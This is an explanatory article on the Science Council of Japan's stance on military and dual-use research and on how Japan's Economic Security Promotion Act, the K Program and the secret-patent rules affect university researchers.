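# The Science Council of Japan on dual-use research and Japan's economic security law

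## What was the Council's position on military research before 2022?

The Science Council of Japan (the Council) is Japan's national academy, which represents scientists of all fields and advises the government. For seven decades it opposed military research, and many universities looked to it for guidance on whether to accept money from the defence ministry. In May 2022 parliament passed a law to support critical technologies in the name of economic security. Two months later the Council told the government that advanced science could no longer be divided simply into dual-use research and the rest.

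The Council was founded in 1949. Until its later reorganisation, it had 210 members and about 2,000 associate members, who represented some 840,000 researchers, according to the French foreign ministry's note *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires* (France Diplomatie). It was a state body with a secretariat in the Cabinet Office, and its charter, reprinted in an annual report (Council, 2020), refers to its legal position as the representative of Japan's scientists. It could issue statements and answer ministers' questions, but could not compel universities to follow its advice.

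The way Council members were chosen changed twice, according to the History of Science Society of Japan's *The Science Council of Japan Must Have True Independence and Autonomy*. Scientists elected them directly until 1984. From 1985, academic societies put candidates forward, and from 2005, sitting members chose new members, whom the prime minister then appointed. The minister in charge of the 2005 reform repeatedly explained that this appointment was a formality.

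Dual-use research produces results that can serve both civilian and military ends. Manufacturers use carbon fibre, for example, in both golf club shafts and fighter aircraft wings. In *Considering the Science Council of Japan's "2017 Statement"*, the historian of science Sugiyama Shigeo (2017) uses this example to point out that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart in materials than in finished products, since a golf club and a fighter are plainly different but may contain the same fibre.

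### The statements of 1950 and 1967

The Council adopted its first statement against military research on 28 April 1950, when Japan had no armed forces. Its members declared that they would never take part in scientific research for the purpose of war. They had in mind the recent wartime projects of Japanese scientists, which Kimoto Tadaaki, president of the History of Science Society of Japan, says included poison gas, biological weapons, human experimentation and work on atomic bombs. According to Sugiyama, the members of 1950 hoped to prevent another war by withholding their labour, and the record of their debate shows that they meant all wars, including wars of self-defence.

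The Council repeated the pledge on 20 October 1967, after press reports that the US Army had funded research and an international physics conference in Japan. It also warned that scientific results always carry a risk of being used in war, whatever the scientist intends, so researchers had to stay on their guard.

Neither statement stopped weapons research elsewhere, and in practice the pledge came to govern only universities. The defence ministry built up its own laboratories and relied heavily on private companies, and its research budget averaged nearly ¥140 billion a year in the first 17 years of this century. Universities, from which most Council members came, employed only about a quarter of Japan's researchers by 2005.

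### The defence ministry grant programme

In fiscal 2015 the defence ministry began funding research at universities, public institutes and companies through the National Security Technology Research Promotion programme, which its Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) runs. The programme pays for basic research, but the ministry planned to develop promising results itself for use in future equipment. The Japan Times (2017) traced the programme in an editorial to the Abe government's 2013 National Security Strategy, which called on government, business and universities to improve defence technology together. The budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in the second and ¥11 billion in the third.

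Universities now had to decide whether to accept money for military research, a decision most of them had been able to avoid. They had done very little military research since the war, but the new money was tempting because the government was cutting their core grants. Universities submitted 58 of the 109 applications in the first year.

In May 2016 the Council decided to set up a 15-member committee on national security and scientific research. Sugita Atsushi, a political scientist at Hosei University, chaired it. Its members included Kobayashi Tadashi, a vice president of Osaka University, and Komorida Akio, whose paper *The Science Council of Japan on ATLA Research Fund* lists the questions before the committee. They included what had changed since 1950 and 1967, how to view dual-use technology, and how security research would affect the openness of science. The committee met eleven times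 and held a public forum in February 2017.

### The 2017 statement and its companion report

The Council issued its new statement on 24 March 2017. Sugita had asked for a vote of the full assembly, but the executive board decided the matter itself. Some engineers on the board reportedly feared that an open debate would end in deadlock.

The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed the Council's two earlier statements, which it attributed to remorse over scientists' cooperation with the war and fear of a repeat. It defined military security research as research for national security by military means, and held that such research at universities is in tension with academic freedom and the sound development of science. The Council objected to government control, arguing that scientists need autonomy and the freedom to publish, whereas a military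 funder may want to steer the work and keep it confidential, even after the project ends. It concluded that the defence ministry's grant programme had "many problems" because ATLA, the ministry's procurement agency, chose projects for their value to future equipment and had its own officials, not outside experts, supervise their progress. The Council called for more civilian research money.

The committee explained its reasoning at greater length in a companion report of 13 April 2017, which the Council later reprinted in *Responses of Research Institutions and Academic Societies to the "Statement on Research for Military Security"* (2020). The committee named three kinds of research that may count as military security research:

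- research with a direct military aim
- research that a military body pays for
- research whose results might find a military use

The committee considered possible military use the hardest of these to judge because the category is so broad, and it conceded that civilian and military research are not easy to tell apart. It held that basic research is not automatically exempt, since a funder can commission it with a military application in view. It also held that researchers cannot simply appeal to self-defence, because defensive and offensive technologies are often hard to separate. The committee gave no worked example of this last point, although much of its argument depended on it.

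The committee advised scientists to make a careful judgement at the "entrance", before the work starts, because they cannot fully control what other people do with their results at the "exit". The content of a project often does not reveal whether it is military, and at the start nobody knows all its eventual uses. The source of the money is usually known, so the Council put it first among the things to consider.

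The Council still treated the funder's identity as only a warning sign. Sugiyama quotes Sugita as saying at the final meeting that the text did not tell universities to refuse all money from ATLA. Sugita also thought that research for a civilian body, such as the economy ministry, might one day turn out to be substantially military. Because projects had to be judged individually, the Council asked universities to set up technical and ethical reviews of the aims, methods and potential applications of any proposal that might count as military security research. It also asked academic societies to write guidelines for their own fields. The Council did not regard such rules as a breach of academic freedom, and the committee noted that life scientists already work under ethical regulation.

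The 2017 statement does not ban dual-use research. The term does not appear in it, and a project with possible military uses goes to a review, which it may pass. In Sugiyama's reading, the Council had stopped trying to separate military research from other research and now wanted universities to separate appropriate from inappropriate research.

Many people still took the statement for a ban, as in Japan Press Weekly's *SCJ adopts statement reaffirming 50-year-old military research ban* (2017). The business daily Nikkei, by contrast, welcomed the fact that the draft did not rule out all defence money. Sugita did not settle the question. He said the statement naturally meant that universities could not apply to the defence ministry grant programme, but also that any university that did apply would have to explain its decision.

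### ATLA's new rules

ATLA had changed its rules before the statement came out. Its officials appeared before the committee on 18 November 2016 and heard the members' objections. For the 2017 round, ATLA revised its call for proposals, contract and administrative procedures. Kajita Takaaki's *Report on "Research Integrity"* (2022), written when he was the Council's president, lists the three points that ATLA now made explicit: it would not restrict the publication of results, give grantees secret information, or classify their results as secret. The 2015 rules had required the researcher and the ministry to check the content of a publication with each other during the project. Under the 2017 rules, the researcher only had to notify ATLA in advance. According to Nishiyama's *Academic Research for Defense* (2021), ATLA's rules also came to include a promise that programme officers would not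 intervene in the research.

The Council was guarded about the new rules. In its 2020 follow-up, it acknowledged that ATLA seemed to have taken its concerns into account to some extent. But it wanted scientists to examine how the programme worked in practice, using evidence from participating institutions, and to consider how ATLA might run it in future. The new rules addressed much of the worry about secrecy but did not change the programme's purpose, to which the Council had also objected.

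### Objections from both sides

Komatsu Toshimitsu, an emeritus professor at Kyushu University, was among the committee members who found this approach too restrictive. According to the minutes of the committee's third meeting (2016), he asked his colleagues to decide first whether, and how far, they accepted Japan's right to defend itself. He argued that research money comes from taxpayers whichever ministry distributes it, and that Japan had to keep up with neighbours such as North Korea. He also thought it selfish of universities to avoid military research while others did it, and compared them to people who oppose dams but enjoy the benefits. Mukai Chiaki, a physician and astronaut, thought the problem was how research is used, not the research itself, and suggested an independent body to monitor its use.

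Other members replied that the question of self-defence divided the whole country and that the committee could not settle it. Sugita had the more practical worry that if the committee approved research for self-defence but could not agree on which technologies qualified, almost any project might pass. These replies are reasonable on the constitutional point, but they do not address Komatsu's complaint about unequal treatment. The committee addressed its advice to universities and gave none directly to scientists in companies or at the defence ministry.

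Some institutions had doubts as well. The Council surveyed 183 of them in early 2018 and received 135 replies. About 45 per cent had set up a review system or were considering one because of the statement, even though it had no legal force. Several complained that they could not tell what counted as military security research. One respondent argued that restricting research at the outset would not prevent military use and would violate the freedom of research. In a separate survey, an engineering society wrote that almost all engineering technology has some possible military use, and that being open about research would do more good than trying to draw a line between military and civilian work.

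Others wanted the Council to go further. The physicist Suto Yasushi agreed that nobody can cleanly separate basic research from defence research by its content, and concluded that research should count as military if a military body funds it. A coalition against military-academic cooperation demanded the abolition of the defence ministry grant programme and did not believe ATLA's assurances about publication. Even Nishihara Masashi, who supported the programme, wrote that publishing all defence research would not strengthen Japan's defences.

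Sugiyama raised probably the most serious problem with the entry check. Once a result is in a journal or a product is on the market, the armed forces can use it no matter who paid for the research, so more civilian funding does not prevent military use. He wanted scientists to pay attention to the exit as well, including work inside the defence ministry, which had requested ¥2.1 billion in its 2017 budget for research on an electromagnetic gun, with little comment from academics. The entry check can protect a university from a funder's interference, but it does far less to keep science out of war, as the members of 1950 had wanted.

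### The refusal of six nominees

On 1 October 2020 Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide appointed 99 of the 105 scholars the Council had nominated as members, leaving out six. The Council (2022) records that the next day its general assembly sent him a formal request about the appointments. More than a thousand academic societies criticised the decision or called for the six to be appointed.

Suga did not say why he refused the six. On 5 November he told the upper house's budget committee that there had been some adjustment before earlier nominations but that it had not worked this time (Koiwai, 2020). The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom (2021), a campaigning group, linked the refusal to the 2017 statement. That may be right, but it is conjecture without an explanation from Suga.

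The government did raise the statement openly that November, when Inoue Shinji, the minister for science and technology policy, asked the Council to reconsider dual-use research.

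## What do the Economic Security Promotion Act and the K Program ask of researchers?

Eighteen months after Inoue's request, on 11 May 2022, parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act (the Act). Friction between the United States and China over advanced technology was growing at the time. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *Economic Security Study Group FY2022 Report* (2023) describes the Act as extending the idea of national security from military threats to economic ones, such as the loss of essential supplies. It has four main parts:

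- Chapter 2 helps companies secure supplies of critical products.
- Chapter 3 makes companies in fields such as telecommunications, banking and air transport notify the government before they install critical equipment or outsource its maintenance.
- Chapter 4 supports research on critical technologies and sets up bodies in which officials and researchers share information.
- Chapter 5 allows the prime minister to keep an invention secret if publishing it would probably endanger national security.

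Chapters 4 and 5 of the Act affect researchers most. The English version on Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation site, predates a 2026 amendment. A technology counts as critical under Article 61 if it is advanced, if it could become important to people's lives and the economy, and if outsiders could endanger the security of the state and its citizens by misusing the technology or the information behind it, or by cutting off products that Japan has to get from abroad.

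This definition covers both civilian and military technology. A quantum sensor might qualify because a foreign navy could copy it, and a medicine might qualify because Japan had come to rely on imports. The Nakasone Peace Institute's study group thought it impossible to identify all the sensitive fields in advance. It wanted basically no limits on international exchange in scientific research that has no specific use, but wanted to protect applied research, including work at universities, that others could easily use for military purposes.

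### How the K Program selects and pays for research

The government funds research on critical technologies through the Key and Advanced Technology R&D Program (K Program). It started the programme in fiscal 2021, before parliament passed the Act, and brought its fund under the Act in October 2022. Takaichi Sanae, then the minister for economic security, linked the programme's name to her predecessor, Kobayashi Takayuki, according to the minutes of an August 2022 meeting.

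Ministers decide which technologies to support, using a list called the R&D Vision. An advisory group, the programme meeting, works on the list first. Under the prime minister's rules for the meeting, last revised in July 2026, it consists of outside experts and officials from the Cabinet Secretariat, the Cabinet Office, the education ministry and the economy ministry. In August 2022, the experts included academics and representatives of business federations and the aerospace industry, and two of the officials came from the National Security Secretariat. The defence ministry is not a full member, but other ministries have attended as observers, according to a 2025 draft revision of the R&D Vision.

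Ministers adopted 27 technologies in September 2022, another 23 in August 2023 and one more in March 2025. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *K Program Holds 14th Meeting on Vision 2.0* (2026) groups these 51 technologies into four areas: oceans; space and aviation; cyberspace and cross-domain technology; and biotechnology. The Cabinet Office and the education and economy ministries then turned the list into 43 research plans.

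Two civilian agencies carry out the plans. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) belongs to the education ministry, and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) to the economy ministry. Each agency received ¥250 billion to fund universities and companies that it selects through calls for proposals. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Current State of the K Program* (2023), the first calls opened on 5 December 2022 and the agencies announced their first selection on 27 March 2023. Research began that May.

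The ¥500 billion total is about 45 times the 2017 budget of the defence ministry grant programme, but it has to last much longer. JST's share is due to run until fiscal 2036.

In its July 2022 paper on research integrity, the Council wrote that it wanted chapter 4 to serve the free development of scholarship at universities. The government can reply that chapter 4 offers funding that no one has to apply for. The government's expert panel on the law had recommended in February 2022 that researchers normally publish their results, while managing sensitive information properly. The lower house also passed a resolution asking the government to designate funds objectively and fairly, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's draft translation, *Lower House Supplementary Resolution* (2022).

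These safeguards protect scientists who want to stay out of the programme, and those who join can reasonably expect to publish. But participants have limited influence over what they study, because ministers decide the list of technologies before the calls for proposals open.

### The public-private council

A scientist who leads a K Program project also has to work with a public-private council. Article 62 of the Act allows a minister who funds research on a critical technology to set up a council if the lead researcher consents. Article 63 requires a council for designated funds such as the K Program's. It does not repeat the consent requirement, so anyone who applies to lead a project should expect to join.

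Each public-private council brings together the lead researcher, the minister responsible for the fund and the prime minister. The ministers can add other researchers, companies and government bodies if they agree. In practice, the ministries and companies that expect to use the results take part. The Act does not name or exclude the defence ministry, so the ministry can join as a possible user of technology funded by a civilian agency.

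The members discuss useful data and how to speed up the research, handle its results and protect information. Because everyone has a duty of secrecy, officials can tell researchers things they would not make public. A ministry could, for example, explain the conditions in which it hopes to use an underwater vehicle.

Under Article 62, people who work or have worked on the business of a public-private council may not disclose or misuse secrets they learned there unless they have a justifiable reason. Article 95 sets the penalty at up to one year in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000.

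The penalty applies to secrets that people learn through the public-private council, and a scientist's own results do not automatically count as secret. But the council's members also discuss how to handle those results, and under the Act they are to manage information in line with what they conclude. A researcher may therefore come under pressure to hold back a paper, even though publication is the norm. The K Program can thus involve more secrecy than the defence ministry's grant programme, under which the ministry promises not to give grantees secret information.

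The Science Council worried about this arrangement. It wanted the government to explain in detail how the public-private council would work, and to be transparent and accountable to scientists in doing so. The government published model rules on 2 December 2022, three days before the first calls opened, and a set of questions and answers the following April. The first public-private council for the K Program met on 25 July 2023.

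Applicants could therefore read the general terms before committing, which meets part of the Council's concern. Accountability is harder to achieve, because if a public-private council restricts a result on the basis of secret information, its members may be unable to explain the decision to other scientists.

### Projects with civilian and military uses

Several K Program technologies have clear military uses. The Cabinet Secretariat's list includes engine designs for hypersonic flight and quieter airframes for supersonic aircraft. JST also funds work on autonomous underwater vehicles and on quantum navigation where GPS does not work, according to the Cabinet Office's *K Program* progress report (2024). Better underwater navigation could help submarines as well as scientists mapping the seabed.

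One NEDO project develops technology for analysing disinformation. Such technology could help a newspaper check a suspicious video or a defence ministry follow a foreign propaganda campaign. The project received a B, on a scale from A to D, in an interim evaluation, as did a project on cyber defence.

Other results have been mixed. Researchers built a prototype quantum navigation device that outperformed a comparable commercial product in the laboratory, and others made the detector for an infrared sensor that can find ships from a satellite. NEDO gave its top grade to three plans, including one on next-generation batteries. It gave a C to the production of blood-clotting products for emergencies. It gave a D to a project on measuring wind along the flight paths of small drones, and stopped that project.

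In August 2026 the Cabinet Office judged that the 38 research plans that had been running for at least six months were broadly on track. That judgement deserves some caution because outside evaluators had examined only 14 of the 43 plans. They had completed an interim evaluation of only one JST project, a feasibility study, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Four Funds on the Second Day of the Autumn Review* (2026).

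### Secret patents

Patent offices normally publish applications, so anyone can read how an invention works. Chapter 5 of the Act makes an exception for inventions whose publication could endanger national security. It also aims to protect inventors' patent rights without compromising that security, according to *Outline of the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2025).

The patent office first checks whether an application belongs to a technology field the government has listed. If it does, the office normally has up to three months to send it to the prime minister for a security review. Inventors can also ask for a review. The prime minister considers how dangerous publication would be, how secrecy would affect industry, and "other circumstances".

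If the prime minister intends to make the invention secret, he or she notifies the applicant, who then has 14 days to submit details of who has access to it. Once notified, the applicant must not publish the invention unless they withdraw the application. They can no longer withdraw after the prime minister has made the invention secret. The secrecy order lasts for up to a year, and the prime minister can renew it a year at a time.

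While the order lasts, the applicant must keep the details secure and needs permission to make or use the invention. Anyone who breaks the ban on disclosure faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to ¥1 million, or both. The Act also restricts filing patent applications abroad for unpublished inventions made in Japan in the listed fields. An inventor who has not yet applied in Japan can ask the patent office in advance whether the restriction applies.

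These rules apply only once someone files a patent application, so they do not stop a scientist from publishing a result that nobody wants to patent. But a university team that applies for a patent and plans to publish soon afterwards may learn a few months later that it has to keep the work secret.

The Council accepted that the system existed but asked the government to consider its effects on academic work, because many technologies have both civilian and military uses. It also asked whether compensation would work in practice, and mentioned Japan's version of the Bayh-Dole rule, which lets universities and companies keep the rights to inventions they make under state contracts. Those rights are worth much less to a university that cannot license or publish the invention.

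The Act contains safeguards. The government had to consult experts before it adopted guidelines for the system, and the lower house asked it to select the technology fields fairly. Article 80 requires the state to compensate applicants for losses that would ordinarily result from secrecy. The prime minister decides the amount, and an applicant who disagrees has six months to go to court.

These provisions suit companies better than scientists. The Act requires the prime minister to consider the effect on industrial development but does not mention scholarship, which can be considered only under "other circumstances". A company can also estimate its lost sales, whereas a scientist may find it hard to put a price on a delayed paper or lost credit for a discovery. The Council's doubts about compensation therefore seem justified, at least for research with no immediate commercial value.

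The Nakasone Peace Institute also saw a problem in the rules on foreign applications. It asked the government to clarify when an invention counts as Japanese, which matters to any laboratory with partners abroad. It recommended that Japan coordinate its secrecy criteria with those of other developed countries.

### The 2026 amendment and the next K Program

On 7 November 2025, Takaichi, by then prime minister, ordered a study of changes to the Act. MLex's *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (2025) gives competition in AI and quantum computing as one of the reasons. According to an expert panel's papers from October 2025, officials had already told the panel that they planned to list critical technology areas. They intended to use the list both to promote technologies and to protect them, so a field that gets more funding might also face more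 restrictions.

Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Japan's K Program Under Review*, a company blog post, that the amendment followed in 2026. The government then put a draft revision of its basic guidelines to an expert panel.

The K Program is also due to change. In October 2026 officials proposed three kinds of support for the next R&D Vision: very large projects on technologies of national importance, projects whose funding grows as they approach practical use, and groups of smaller projects that explore the same problem in parallel. The officials want to shorten the wait before research starts and make it easier to change or stop a project. The National Security Council, the government's main body for security policy, would discuss the choice of technologies before ministers adopt the new Vision in 2027. The Cabinet Office has appointed 27 experts from universities, research institutes and industry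 to advise on which technologies to select.

JST has struggled to spend the existing programme's money. It had committed ¥166.3 billion of the ¥250 billion by the end of fiscal 2025, and about ¥82 billion still had no recipient in November 2026. On 13 November, reviewers in a government spending review concluded that JST should promptly return money that had gone uncommitted for too long. They also criticised the programme's targets as too vague to show whether projects were making progress.

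### The new think tank

On 17 November 2026 the government announced the creation of the Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy (ICETS). It will study technologies such as AI and quantum computing, advise the government and train specialists. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Establishes Think Tank on Advanced Tech*, reported that ICETS would start with ten staff under Ogawa Hiroyuki, chairman of the construction equipment maker Komatsu.

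Two universities, the Institute of Science Tokyo and Hokkaido University, set up ICETS with the Institute for Future Engineering, a research foundation, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Cabinet Office Think Tank ICETS Established* (2026). They plan to expand it to more than 100 people by fiscal 2029, including some who also hold other posts. ICETS is also meant to help select technologies for the K Program, so academics may gain some of the influence over its research subjects that they have lacked so far.

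Article 64 of the Act allows the prime minister to commission studies of critical technologies from an organisation that has the necessary expertise and can keep information secure. The Cabinet Office calls ICETS the "main candidate" for this role, so the institute did not receive it automatically when it was founded.

In 2023 the Cabinet Office planned to create the think tank by a special law, with secrecy as one of its requirements. ICETS is instead an ordinary incorporated association, and the Cabinet Office did not explain the change when it announced the institute. If the prime minister commissions ICETS under Article 64, its staff will have a duty of secrecy like that of a public-private council's members, with the same penalty for breaking it.

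## What did the Council tell the government in July 2022, and was it a reversal?

The Council reached Inoue's question through a study of research integrity, a term Japanese scientists had mostly used to mean preventing fraud. From early 2021 a subcommittee under Yoshimura Shinobu, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, interviewed research managers at three universities. In 2022 it heard twice from a Cabinet Office official, the second time about the K Program. It published a paper in January 2022 and revised it because Russia had invaded Ukraine, parliament had passed the Act and the G7 countries had taken up the subject.

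The revised paper came out on Friday 22 July 2022, with a message from the Council's president, Kajita Takaaki, explaining it to universities. Kobayashi Takayuki, who was minister for science and technology policy as well as economic security, met Kajita the same day. He later told the Council's assembly that he had found the paper hard for the public to follow and had asked for something clearer. The Council's papers for the assembly record two questions from him:

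- What should researchers keep in mind when they work on advanced technologies such as AI and quantum technology?
- Given that advanced science has "diversity and ambivalence of uses", what attitude should academics take towards it, including towards what people used to call the dual-use problem?

Kajita also used the phrase about diversity and ambivalence in his message that day, so the second question started from a premise the Council already accepted. He sent his reply on Monday 25 July, after the subcommittee and the executive board checked it.

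The Council had reason to want good relations with the minister. The government was deciding the Council's future, and Kobayashi Takayuki had intended to announce a plan by the summer. On 10 August he told the assembly that he regretted not having it ready. The Council was also still asking the government to appoint the six nominees whom Suga had refused. But the main idea of Kajita's reply was already in the revised paper, which the subcommittee had approved on 30 June, three weeks before the minister asked his questions. This timing suggests that Kajita was not just writing what the minister wanted to hear. The Cabinet Office (2023) later reproduced the reply among the papers for an expert panel on the Council's future.

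### What the reply contains

The Council's reply is about a page long. Kajita began by endorsing research on AI, the life sciences, quantum technology, space and the oceans. He called these fields indispensable to human well-being and important to Japan's competitiveness, and wanted Japan to pursue them in balance with other kinds of scholarship. The K Program supports most of these fields.

He then wrote that advanced science always has varied and ambivalent uses, so it has become difficult to divide it simply into dual-use research and the rest. This is probably true, at least for a field like AI. Software that finds cracks in a bridge from photographs can be adapted to find vehicles from the air, and its developers may not foresee that use when they start.

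Kajita next claimed that it is unrealistic to sort technologies strictly by their potential for diversion to other uses and to treat them uniformly on that basis. He was rejecting one way of sorting research, by what someone could do with the results, so a university can accept his claim and still ask what a project is for and who is paying for it.

Kajita advised that researchers and universities should manage such research appropriately as it progresses, with scientists taking the lead and weighing the openness of their results and laboratories against the demands of security. The tone had changed since 2017, when the Council mainly discussed government demands for secrecy as a threat to universities. Kajita now treated security as something scientists should take into account, but he did not explain how much it should count or what should happen when it conflicts with openness.

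Kajita ended by promising to discuss with researchers and officials how universities could smoothly carry out research with varied uses, which suggests that the Council did not want to discourage such research.

Kajita did not use the word "military" in the reply or mention the 2017 statement. He used "security" only once, without indicating whether he meant defence, export controls or economic security. The Council thus neither repeated nor withdrew its opposition to military research, which allowed very different interpretations.

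### What the Council means by research integrity

Kajita proposed research integrity as the guide for managing advanced research. The Council defines research integrity as the soundness and fairness that scientists should themselves ensure in work that society supports with money, facilities and trust. It also includes the management needed to make that work transparent and accountable.

Research integrity used to mean preventing misconduct such as fabricating data and plagiarizing. From about 2018, officials in the United States and Britain began to worry that foreign governments were obtaining advanced technology through universities, and the term also came to cover foreign ties. A professor who already declares consulting fees from a company might now also have to declare a post at a foreign university.

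Other countries often treat research integrity and research security as separate subjects. Yoshimura told the assembly that the Council had deliberately treated security as part of integrity. He thought a separate policy on security would be purely defensive, while an approach based on integrity would let scientists pursue the research they considered necessary and explain to society how they were handling the risks. Kajita added that the underlying purpose was to protect academic freedom.

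The revised paper therefore advises universities to manage risks without trying to eliminate them. Yoshimura gave the example of a university that refuses all foreign students, which would reduce the risk of leaks but greatly harm research. The subcommittee also cited a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON concluded that universities could handle many problems of foreign influence through disclosure and that the government should not put new restrictions on areas of basic research. In its advice on guidelines, reprinted in the Council's executive board papers, the subcommittee wanted staff to be able to report risks without fear of reprisal or censorship.

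Members of the assembly described a less liberal practice. Since May 2022, Japan's export rules had covered some transfers of technology to people living in Japan, if these amounted to giving it to someone abroad. Aizawa Kiyoharu said colleagues at his university had discussed keeping certain students out of laboratory meetings, and he objected to applying rules well beyond the projects that needed them. Koshihara Shinya said he had to warn applicants at entrance interviews that they might not be able to do research in his laboratory. He complained that the lack of clear standards made screening a heavy burden, and wanted the state to help.

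Research integrity is also a limited guide to military research, because it concerns how scientists conduct their work and what they disclose about it. A team could declare all its funding and foreign ties while designing a missile.

### The press and the Council's denial

Jiji Press reported on 27 July that the reply could be interpreted as a change in the Council's stance. At a press conference that day, the Council insisted that it had not approved military research itself and that its position had not changed. Jiji included this denial in its Japanese report but not in its English one, which attributed the talk of a change to "pundits".

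Other journalists went further. According to the minutes of the Council's assembly on 10 August, the historian Kurita Yoshiko complained that some reports had described the Council as steering towards acceptance of military research. Kobayashi Tadashi, the only member of the 2017 committee present, said reporters had repeatedly asked whether the Council had withdrawn the 2017 statement. He had tried, with limited success, to persuade them that this was an outdated way to pose the problem, though some outlets reported his explanation.

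The journalists' question was reasonable, because Kajita had answered a minister's question about dual-use research without mentioning the 2017 statement, which was still in force. A sentence reaffirming that statement would have prevented most of the confusion.

### The assembly debate

Yoshimura presented the revised paper to the assembly. His slides included extracts from the 2017 statement and its companion report as reference material, but he skipped them. Several members brought the subject up anyway.

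Kurita argued that the reply restated the Council's 2017 position and added more about transparency and international exchange. The Council had already recognised in 2017 that nobody could realistically judge from the research itself whether others would divert it to military use, so it had told universities to check where the money came from.

She was right that the two texts share the same reasoning, but they give different advice. Both start from the difficulty of sorting research. In 2017 the Council therefore advised an entry check, in which a project is judged before it starts. In 2022 Kajita instead advised management during the project, and did not mention the source of the money. Yoshimura confirmed that the subcommittee did not want universities to sort projects only at the start. He pointed out that ordinary basic research may later touch on sensitive information, so universities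 have to pay attention throughout. This advice supplements the entry check without contradicting it, but a university that read only the 2022 reply would not know that the Council still wanted the check.

Kobayashi Tadashi defended the reply by arguing that the Council had never banned dual-use research, so it could not now lift a ban. He also thought "dual-use" was almost useless as an analytic concept. If nearly all emerging technology is dual-use and nobody can identify the harmful part in advance, a rule based on the concept must permit everything or forbid everything. He added that scientists' lack of control over their results has a good side, because other people find creative uses for them. He concluded that scientists needed a new way of managing research, and described the revised paper as a more sophisticated version of the 2017 position, adapted to changed circumstances.

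He is right that the Council never banned dual-use research, but that does not settle whether it still stood by the pledges it had upheld in 2017. Reporters were also asking about military research, on which the Council had taken a much firmer line. He also described the change more candidly than the Council did when it told the press that nothing had changed.

Sano Masahiro, of Meiji University's business school, thought the Council was making science look more uniform than it is. Kajita's message and the revised paper both cited the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, which had used the discovery of nuclear fission to show that almost all research carries potential risks and benefits. Sano objected that the discovery alone did not produce a bomb, since someone also had to enrich uranium, and that German physicists failed to turn it into a weapon.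 He said discovery, invention and product development are distinct stages, and scientists can make different moral judgements at each. He thought it was acceptable to study how nuclei split, but wrong for Japanese physicists to work on enrichment for a wartime weapon.

Kobayashi Tadashi largely agreed and admitted that the example had made him uneasy too, but he noted that the number of published papers on fission fell sharply soon after its discovery, which suggests that scientists quickly understood what it might lead to. He also narrowed his claim, saying that uses were especially hard to separate in emerging fields such as AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and that the Council should not extend the point to all of science.

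Sano's objection makes the reply more useful, because if the stages of research differ, a university that manages a project as it progresses can watch for specific points, such as when a general method becomes a component of a weapon. Kajita had recommended this kind of management but had not identified any such points.

The most far-reaching criticism came from Uyama Tomohiko, a specialist in Central Asia. He said being careful about defence ministry money was no longer enough, because many ministries were now involved in security research and many scientists would be drawn into it, willingly or not. He wanted the Council to issue new guidance and create a way for scientists to have informed discussions about what their work meant for security. Yoshimura and Kobayashi Tadashi answered other points but did not respond directly to this proposal.

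### One drone project with two funders

To assess Uyama's criticism, suppose a university team is developing AI that lets a group of drones search an area together after losing radio contact. The team wants to find earthquake survivors, but an army could use the same software to find enemy soldiers. The government was interested in military applications of this general kind. Its 2022 innovation strategy called for research on applying AI to Japan's defence, as Kurosaki Masahiro notes in his work on autonomous weapons and international law.

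Suppose the defence ministry grant programme funds the project first, and the K Program later funds the same work through JST. The Council's 2022 advice to weigh openness against security implies at least the last two questions below, though the Council did not provide a checklist.

| Question | Defence ministry grant | K Program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team have a direct military aim? (2017) | No | No |
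| Does a military body pay? (2017) | Yes | No |
| Might the results have a military use? (2017) | Yes | Yes |
| Might the team receive secret information? (2022) | No, under the ministry's rules | Yes, through the public-private council |
| Can the team publish? (2022) | Yes, after notifying the ministry | Normally, but the public-private council discusses how to handle results |

Under the 2017 approach, defence ministry funding is a clear warning sign, so the university should review the project before it starts. When JST takes over the funding, that sign disappears, although the software and its possible uses are the same. The university should still review the project because the results might have a military use, but it could easily overlook the need for a review.

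Under the 2022 approach, the change of funder matters for almost the opposite reason, because the K Program can involve more secrecy. The university would repeatedly have to weigh openness against security, for instance when the team joins the public-private council, admits a foreign student or wants to publish.

The reply leaves two of the 2017 tests unchanged. A university can still ask whether a project has a direct military aim or whether a military body is funding it. Possible military use can now only be a reason to look more closely at a project. It no longer does much to distinguish one project from another, since almost any work on drone control would qualify.

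Sano had already suggested a better test in his submission to the 2017 committee, which distinguished the researcher's purpose from the funder's. A scientist may intend to help earthquake victims, but if the defence ministry selects the project because it may help to develop military equipment, the project also has a military purpose. Sano added that if the ministry's grants really had no such purpose, the government should move the money to the education ministry's budget for ordinary science.

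He wanted universities to ask whether the funder is a military organisation and whether its purpose is military. The first question doesn't reveal any military involvement when JST pays for the drone project, but the second is still useful. The university can ask why ministers put the technology on their list, which ministries expect to use the results, and whether the defence ministry will join the public-private council. The answers may be mixed, since officials may want the same drones for both disaster relief and defence, but they would at least give the reviewers something to judge.

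In his reply, Kajita did not explain what a university should do if it finds that a civilian agency is funding work mainly for the defence ministry's benefit, or when it should stop a project rather than keep managing it. By the third year of a project, the university has signed contracts and hired staff, and students may be relying on the work for their degrees. Refusing a project at the start is much easier, which is a good argument for keeping the entry check alongside later reviews.

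The reply left the Council's opposition to military research unchanged, so it was not a reversal. But the Council did change its advice on handling research that has several uses. It shifted attention from who funds a project to how the project is conducted, just as the government was starting to fund security research through civilian agencies. The denial of 27 July obscured this change.

### The opinion of September 2023

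The subcommittee, whose members included Kajita, Yoshimura and Kobayashi Tadashi, turned its paper into a formal opinion on 21 September 2023. The executive summary of the Science Council of Japan's *Challenges and responses of the scientific community to the increasing openness* (2023) keeps the earlier definition of research integrity and the view that it is no longer easy to regulate technology in advance according to its potential for diversion.

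The subcommittee thought universities could not easily separate research from teaching within a single campus laboratory. It therefore recommended that they conduct research involving highly confidential or sensitive information in well-managed laboratories off campus, under individual contracts with participating researchers and students. The drone team might have to move to such a laboratory if it received secrets through a public-private council.

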